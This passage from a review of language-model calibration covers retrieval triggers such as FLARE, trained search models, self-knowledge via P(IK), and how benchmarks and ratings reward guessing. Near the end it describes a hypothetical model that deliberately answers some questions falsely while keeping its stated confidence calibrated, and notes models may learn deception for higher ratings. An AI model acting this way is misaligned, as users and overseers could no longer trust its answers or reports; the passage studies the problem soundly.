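| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 45.0 | 49.8 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
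| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 23.8 | 31.4 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 65.0 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 42.4 | 37.8 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 37.2 | 41.0 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

FLARE's AUROC is close to chance on some datasets and lower than mean entropy's on all six. Both methods start from the model's token probabilities, so those probabilities contain more information about what the model knows than FLARE's rule extracts. The comparison slightly favours mean entropy, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues fitted its cut-off to training questions from each dataset and left FLARE's settings as published. But a better cut-off would not by itself improve the ranking that AUROC measures.

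Mean entropy's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because on every dataset but TriviaQA it triggered a search for at least 88% of questions, which is close to always searching. Searching selectively did help on TriviaQA, where mean entropy triggered a search for only 30% of questions and accuracy was still higher than with always or never searching.

FLARE did better than mean entropy on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it made 2.85 searches per question. A method that searches at every reasoning step, regardless of the model's confidence, scored higher still, at 45.4%, and made 4.38 searches per question. On these questions, searching repeatedly seems to matter more than searching when the model is unsure.

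In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found FLARE less accurate than a single retrieval in all six of their tests, which covered three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on two datasets. In four of the tests, FLARE was less accurate than no retrieval. They attribute this to poor calibration and propose a retrieval trigger that ignores the model's probabilities. Their system counts how often the names in a question appear in the model's training text, and checks whether two names that the model connects ever appear near each other there. On questions about the rarest names, their system scored 10 to 17 points higher than no retrieval, while FLARE scored barely higher.

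Min and colleagues take this to mean that models can't recognize when they lack knowledge about rare names. But FLARE did run searches on those questions, so poor queries may also have contributed. A draft about an obscure person can easily contain invented details that the masking doesn't remove.

FLARE raised accuracy on biomedical questions from 55.2% to 63.4%, but the model had to generate about thirteen times as much text as it did without retrieval. Min and colleagues suspect that technical terms trigger its searches. In *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025), a version of FLARE limited to one search, with a threshold of 0.5, searched on 98% to 100% of questions. A simpler trigger in the same paper matched the accuracy of always searching but searched on roughly 5% to 25% of questions. *HALT* (2026) reports that no single threshold preserved FLARE's accuracy on all three of its datasets.

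### Models trained to search

Another approach is to train a model to decide when to search. Jiang and colleagues tried this without training, using examples in the prompt to show text-davinci-003 how to write search requests. The model wrote too few, so they raised the probability of the opening bracket that begins a request. It still scored only 42.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

*Search-R1* (2025) trains a model to search using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many times and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. *R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does the same, but its model also writes out the evidence it found. The model earns one reward for its final answer and another if a second model can answer the question from that evidence. Nobody tells the model when to search, and it searched more as training went on.

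Zhao and colleagues trained Search-R1 and R-Search on 2WikiMultihopQA and also tested them on HotpotQA. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, exact match on HotpotQA was 19.6% without retrieval, 17.8% with FLARE and 37.4% with one retrieval. Search-R1 scored 48.4% and R-Search 52.2%.

*DeepRAG* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to decide when to search, a choice that FLARE leaves to a threshold. The method splits a question into steps, has the model try each step both from memory and with a search, and keeps the path that reaches the right answer with the fewest searches. The model then learns from those paths. On PopQA, which was not part of the training, it scored 42.5% with Llama-3-8B, against FLARE's 28.8%. The training uses whether the model's unaided answers led to the right result, which token probabilities don't show.

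These comparisons are probably somewhat unfair to FLARE. Most use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and FLARE may do worse than no retrieval there because it suits models of that size badly. But FLARE also did worse on OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4.1, where Min and colleagues measured 49.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA, against 54.7% without retrieval and 60.0% with a single retrieval. They could not run it on GPT-5-chat because of limits on what OpenAI's interface provides. FLARE's idea of searching with a draft of the next sentence has better support than its use of low probability to decide when to search.

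### Ranking documents by attention

FLARE used existing search tools, mainly BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query. A year earlier, in *Retrieval as Attention*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2022) had built a search engine into the language model.

Jiang and colleagues used T5, a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. In each layer of a transformer, attention scores determine how much each token's representation draws on every other token. The network computes a score by multiplying two vectors, one for each token. They realized that the same scores could show how relevant a document is to a question.

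The first 12 layers of their model process the question and the documents separately, so the system can process the whole collection in advance. The next layer computes attention scores A between each question token i and each document token j. The document's relevance is

r(q, d) = average over i of (max over j of A_ij).

A document therefore ranks highly if most words in the question have a close match somewhere in it.

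T5's attention scores didn't retrieve documents well without further training. The best set put a document containing the answer in the top ten for 43.5% of questions, compared with 55.5% for BM25. Jiang and colleagues suggest that T5 had only learned to relate tokens within short texts, not across millions of documents.

Search engines that find documents for a language model usually learn from questions paired with relevant documents, but Jiang and colleagues used only questions and answers. As the model writes an answer, its attention shows which documents it is drawing on. They trained the search engine's relevance scores to match that attention, while also training the model to answer correctly. After each round of training, the improved model fetched new documents for the next round.

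On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the trained model ranked a document containing the answer in its top five 77.4% of the time. The figure was 45.9% for BM25 and 75.7% for ColBERT-NQ, a strong system trained on labelled documents. The model answered 54.7% of the questions correctly, about the same as a larger system with separate parts for searching and reading (54.4%).

Better ranking did not always produce better answers. In a smaller experiment, removing the training on relevance lowered the share of questions whose top-ranked document was useful from 41.9% to 21.7%, but accuracy fell only from 46.3% to 46.0%. The model reads 100 documents at a time, so it can often find the answer further down the list.

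The design also made the model easier to adapt to new subjects. Training on biomedical questions and answers improved both its search and its answers, whereas the same approach made an older system, RAG, stop finding relevant documents. The main drawback is that the system stores a vector for every token in the collection, which takes more space and makes searches slower than storing one per passage.

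### Training on questions before documents

Retrieval adds a delay to every answer. The alternative is to train new facts into the model's weights, but Llama-2 7B still failed most questions about the documents it had trained on. Jiang and colleagues call this the "perplexity curse". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text d of n tokens:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(d_t | d_<t)), summed over the tokens t.

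A model's perplexity on a text is 1 if it gives every token a probability of 1, and 2 if it gives every token a probability of one half. The "perplexity curse" is that a model may be unable to answer questions about a text even when its perplexity on that text is close to 1.

For example, an article on the film *Oppenheimer* says in the middle that "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame", without repeating the film's name. The model can learn to predict her name from the words just before it and still not produce it when someone asks who edited *Oppenheimer*. As with BERT, what the model can recall depends on the wording of the prompt.

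The standard method is to train a model on documents first and then on questions with answers. Jiang and colleagues reversed the order, hoping that a model already trained on the kinds of questions people ask would take in documents in a more useful form. They used Wikipedia articles about 2023, which is later than most of Llama-2's training text, and had language models write questions about them. They tested the model on questions about 256 film articles and trained it only on questions about other films.

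| Training of Llama-2 7B | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 9.5 |
| All documents, then questions (standard) | 30.3 |
| Everything mixed together | 39.4 |
| Questions, then their documents, then the test documents | 32.5 |
| Questions mixed with their documents, then the test documents | 45.4 |
| Questions, then questions mixed with their documents, then the test documents | 48.1 |
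| No further training, but with the document in the input | 72.2 |

Training the model on questions first and then on documents helped little, because the model forgot the questions. Its accuracy on them fell from nearly perfect to 30% after it was trained on the corresponding documents. Mixing questions and documents during training prevented this.

To isolate the effect of order, the researchers kept each question next to its document and varied only which came first. Repeating the questions three times before the document gave 38.2%, against 27.2% for the reverse. When they spread the repetitions over three passes through the data, the gap narrowed, with scores of 45.9% and 43.2%, so how much order matters depends on the rest of the schedule. The method that scored 45.4% with three passes scored 33.3% with one, not far above the standard recipe.

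The benefit carried over to other material. After training on subjects other than film, the model scored 36.9% on the film questions, compared with 23.6% with the standard recipe. On 93 similar questions that people had asked on Google, the scores were 29.0% and 21.5%, a difference of only seven questions.

Even the best variant scores 24 points lower than the model does when it is given the document. Training on new documents also made the model forget some of what it had learned, which retrieval avoids because it doesn't change the weights. Jiang and colleagues measured whether the answers were right, but not whether the model's confidence in the new facts was justified.

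## What does calibration tell us about a model's honesty?

A model can give more right answers without its confidence becoming any more accurate, and neither of these makes it honest. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.4. Four things can then go well or badly:

- The model is right if it answers "Canberra".
- Its probabilities are calibrated if answers with a probability of 0.6 turn out to be right 60% of the time.
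- It states its confidence accurately if it writes "probably Canberra, but I'm not certain" and not "definitely Canberra".
- It reports what it takes to be true if it answers "Canberra" even to a user who clearly expects "Sydney".

Honesty concerns the answer a model gives the user and how sure it says it is. If a model had learned from bad text that Sydney is Australia's capital, it would be honest but wrong to answer "Sydney".

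Calibrated probabilities don't stop a model from sounding certain. A model with no information about a person's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is perfectly calibrated. If it then writes down one of those dates, the text doesn't show how low the probability was. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. The variation suggests that its probability was spread over many dates, but each answer was stated as fact.

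Calibrated confidence can also be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, as when a model gives every answer the same confidence.

### From reliability to honesty

Jiang and colleagues argued that calibration matters because models make mistakes and people need to know how far to trust each answer, especially in fields like healthcare and finance, where mistakes can have serious consequences. Their example was a mock medical chatbot, built on GPT-3, that encouraged suicide when a user asked about it. Better calibration would not obviously have prevented this, because the chatbot gave dangerous advice rather than a doubtful fact.

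Kadavath and colleagues explicitly linked calibration to honesty in 2022. They wanted to train honest AI systems, and reasoned that a system can report its confidence faithfully only if it can recognize what it does and doesn't know. They used "honesty" as an umbrella term for truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, revealing one's reasoning, and not deceiving. On a narrower definition, calibration isn't part of honesty, but a model needs something like it to tell people how sure they should be.

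Saurav Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. Each question listed its options with letters, and the model's confidence in an option was the probability it gave that option's letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, including MMLU, a broad test on which UnifiedQA had an expected calibration error of 0.222.

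Model size, question format and worked examples probably explain much of the difference. Kadavath and colleagues found that their own models were generally better calibrated when the models were larger, the answer options were lettered and the prompt included five examples. Lettered options help because each letter is a single token, so different wordings of an answer don't split its probability.

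The models were well calibrated when choosing among lettered options, but this didn't show that they could judge an answer on its own. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. To choose it correctly, a model has to decide whether any of the other answers is true, rather than just compare them.

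The researchers had models write an answer and then judge whether it was true or false. Without examples, the probability the models assigned to "true" usually stayed near 50%. With twenty examples, this probability was reasonably well calibrated, and answers the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general.

They also tested whether a model could predict its success before answering. They had it answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained an extra output of the model to predict the fraction of correct answers, which they call P(IK), for "I know". On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. After training on trivia alone, it also worked for arithmetic (0.93), but much less well for math word problems (0.62) and completing stories (0.61). Its calibration on unfamiliar tasks was often poor.

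P(IK) also changed when the input included a document, though the researchers had trained it only on questions without documents. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the input raised it to 78%.

### Is this self-knowledge?

Kadavath and colleagues argue that a model must know something about its own abilities if its confidence that it can answer questions is calibrated. They also raise the main objection, that this confidence, P(IK), may only measure how hard a question is in general. Similarly, a teacher who doesn't know what any one pupil has learned can often predict which exam questions most pupils will fail.

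To test this, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training text on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only A got right and 41% on those only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 41% and 48%. General difficulty can't explain this pattern, because it would move both models' predictions in the same direction. But the differences are small, and each model still gave itself about a 41% chance on questions it got wrong and the other got right.

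The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted its own successes better than model A predicted them, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.85, but the two predicted A's successes equally well. Most of what P(IK) captures therefore doesn't depend on access to the model whose successes are being predicted.

A high P(IK) doesn't always mean knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three quarters of the time, even if it didn't know what "composite" meant.

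*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that don't exist. Models treated these much like rare real concepts, and they are more likely to make things up about rare concepts than common ones. So whatever self-knowledge they have seems weakest on rare and nonexistent concepts, where users most need it.

Kadavath and colleagues found a little self-knowledge in language models, in the sense of predicting one's own successes better than another model can. Calibration can't show whether a model is aware of its own state, because a separate program could study the model's past answers and produce well-calibrated confidences for it. The decision trees in Jiang's calibration study partly did this.

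### Why training can reward guessing

These results mostly come from models that had not been through post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training can damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

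Their explanation starts with the pretraining objective, which penalizes a model for giving the actual text a low probability. If the model's high probabilities were systematically too high, scaling them down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to correct them. Reinforcement learning instead shifts probability towards whatever earns the most reward.

But a calibrated pretrained model will still make things up. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on its error rate. Leaving out terms that are small when there are many training examples and many possible wrong answers, it is

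error rate ≥ s − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once and δ is close to zero, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but its probabilities would then no longer match the training text.

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked gave no credit for "I don't know".

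They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average by answering, so it should abstain. At 95% it would gain half a point. To do well at every target, a model needs probabilities that reflect its chances of being right, and it has to act on them.

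Human ratings can encourage guessing too. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models trained on those ratings learn the same preference. These arguments show that developers have reasons to train models that guess, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from benchmarks or ratings.

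### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, built AA-Omniscience to counter this incentive. The test asks difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and penalizes wrong answers. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the firm defines a model's "hallucination rate" as

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

This is how often the model gave a wrong answer, out of all the questions it didn't get right.

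The rate varied widely among leading models in fall 2026. Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The firm's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and Claude Opus 5.5's score of 48 implies that it got about 65 questions in 100 right and 17 wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 right and about 5 wrong. Opus gave more correct answers, but about one in five of its answers was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen for Carbon.

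The rate measures how readily a model abstains. It can't measure calibration, because the formula doesn't include the model's confidence. A model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%, whatever its probabilities were. If a model instead answered every question with "I'm 60% sure" and was right 60% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, yet its rate would be 100%.

The results contain some evidence that Carbon can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If it had abstained at random, it would presumably have been wrong much more often on the questions it did answer. But this doesn't show whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

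Guessing rates can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. In the October version of its main model ranking, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. If a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and abstains on the rest, one more right answer would add 0.01 points to its overall score and one wrong answer would subtract 0.01, so a guess is worthwhile only if it has a better than even chance of being right. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, though the model isn't told this threshold and the penalty covers only this one test.

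Other published hallucination rates can't be compared with these. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and later that day gave 2%, both far below the 51% that Artificial Analysis found.

### Putting confidence into words

Abstaining gives the user no answer, even when the model has a reasonable idea of it. A doctor may find "I estimate that it is condition A with 60% confidence, though B is possible" more useful than an unhedged diagnosis or a refusal. Kadavath and colleagues tried having models state a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

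*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to whole paragraphs, which can contain many claims. Band, Li and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts from it. When readers are 60% sure of something after reading the text, they should be right 60% of the time.

Llama 2 7B was trained in two stages. In the first, Llama wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model summarized them with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. Llama then learned to write such summaries. In the second, a program read Llama's paragraph and assigned probabilities to possible answers to a related question. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true answer.

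Unlike right-or-wrong grading, this reward discourages bluffing. Suppose claims of this kind are true 60% of the time. The average reward is −0.67 if the text leads the reader to forecast 60%, but −1.23 if it leads the reader to forecast 95%, because the reward penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The resulting model had a much lower ECE than versions trained only to be factual, and was at least as accurate. This held with human readers on trivia and with simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. Its ECE was comparable to GPT-4's, although GPT-4 got far more facts right. The readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the results apply best to people who rely entirely on the model.

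The training didn't include biographies, but its effect carried over to them. In a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the model stated 75% confidence in one claim about his career and 50% in another. It was also "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland", when he was born in South Africa. A reader would be right to doubt either country, but would still wrongly think it was one of the two.

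This method rewards wording that matches the facts, which may differ from wording that matches the model's own probabilities. The first stage ties the wording to how often the model makes each claim. The second rewards any wording that helps readers forecast accurately, even if it no longer reflects those frequencies.

### What calibration cannot detect

Poor calibration isn't evidence of lying. UnifiedQA was badly overconfident when it gave the wrong answer "respiration" a confidence of 1.00, but nothing suggests that it had the right answer and withheld it.

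A model can be well calibrated and still lie. Suppose a model could answer every question in a test correctly, but deliberately answers three in ten falsely and says "70% sure" every time. Its stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, and it would look like a model that knew less and was honest about it.

Kadavath and colleagues say their work doesn't address deception, which a model might learn if deception earned it higher ratings from people. They also note that their tests can't separate the truth from what people say. If a misconception is common in the training text and appears in the answer key, a model that repeats it with high confidence will count as right and well calibrated.

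To catch a deliberate falsehood, researchers need evidence, other than the model's stated confidence, of what the model takes to be true. One possible source is the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that these activations carry some information about whether an answer is correct.
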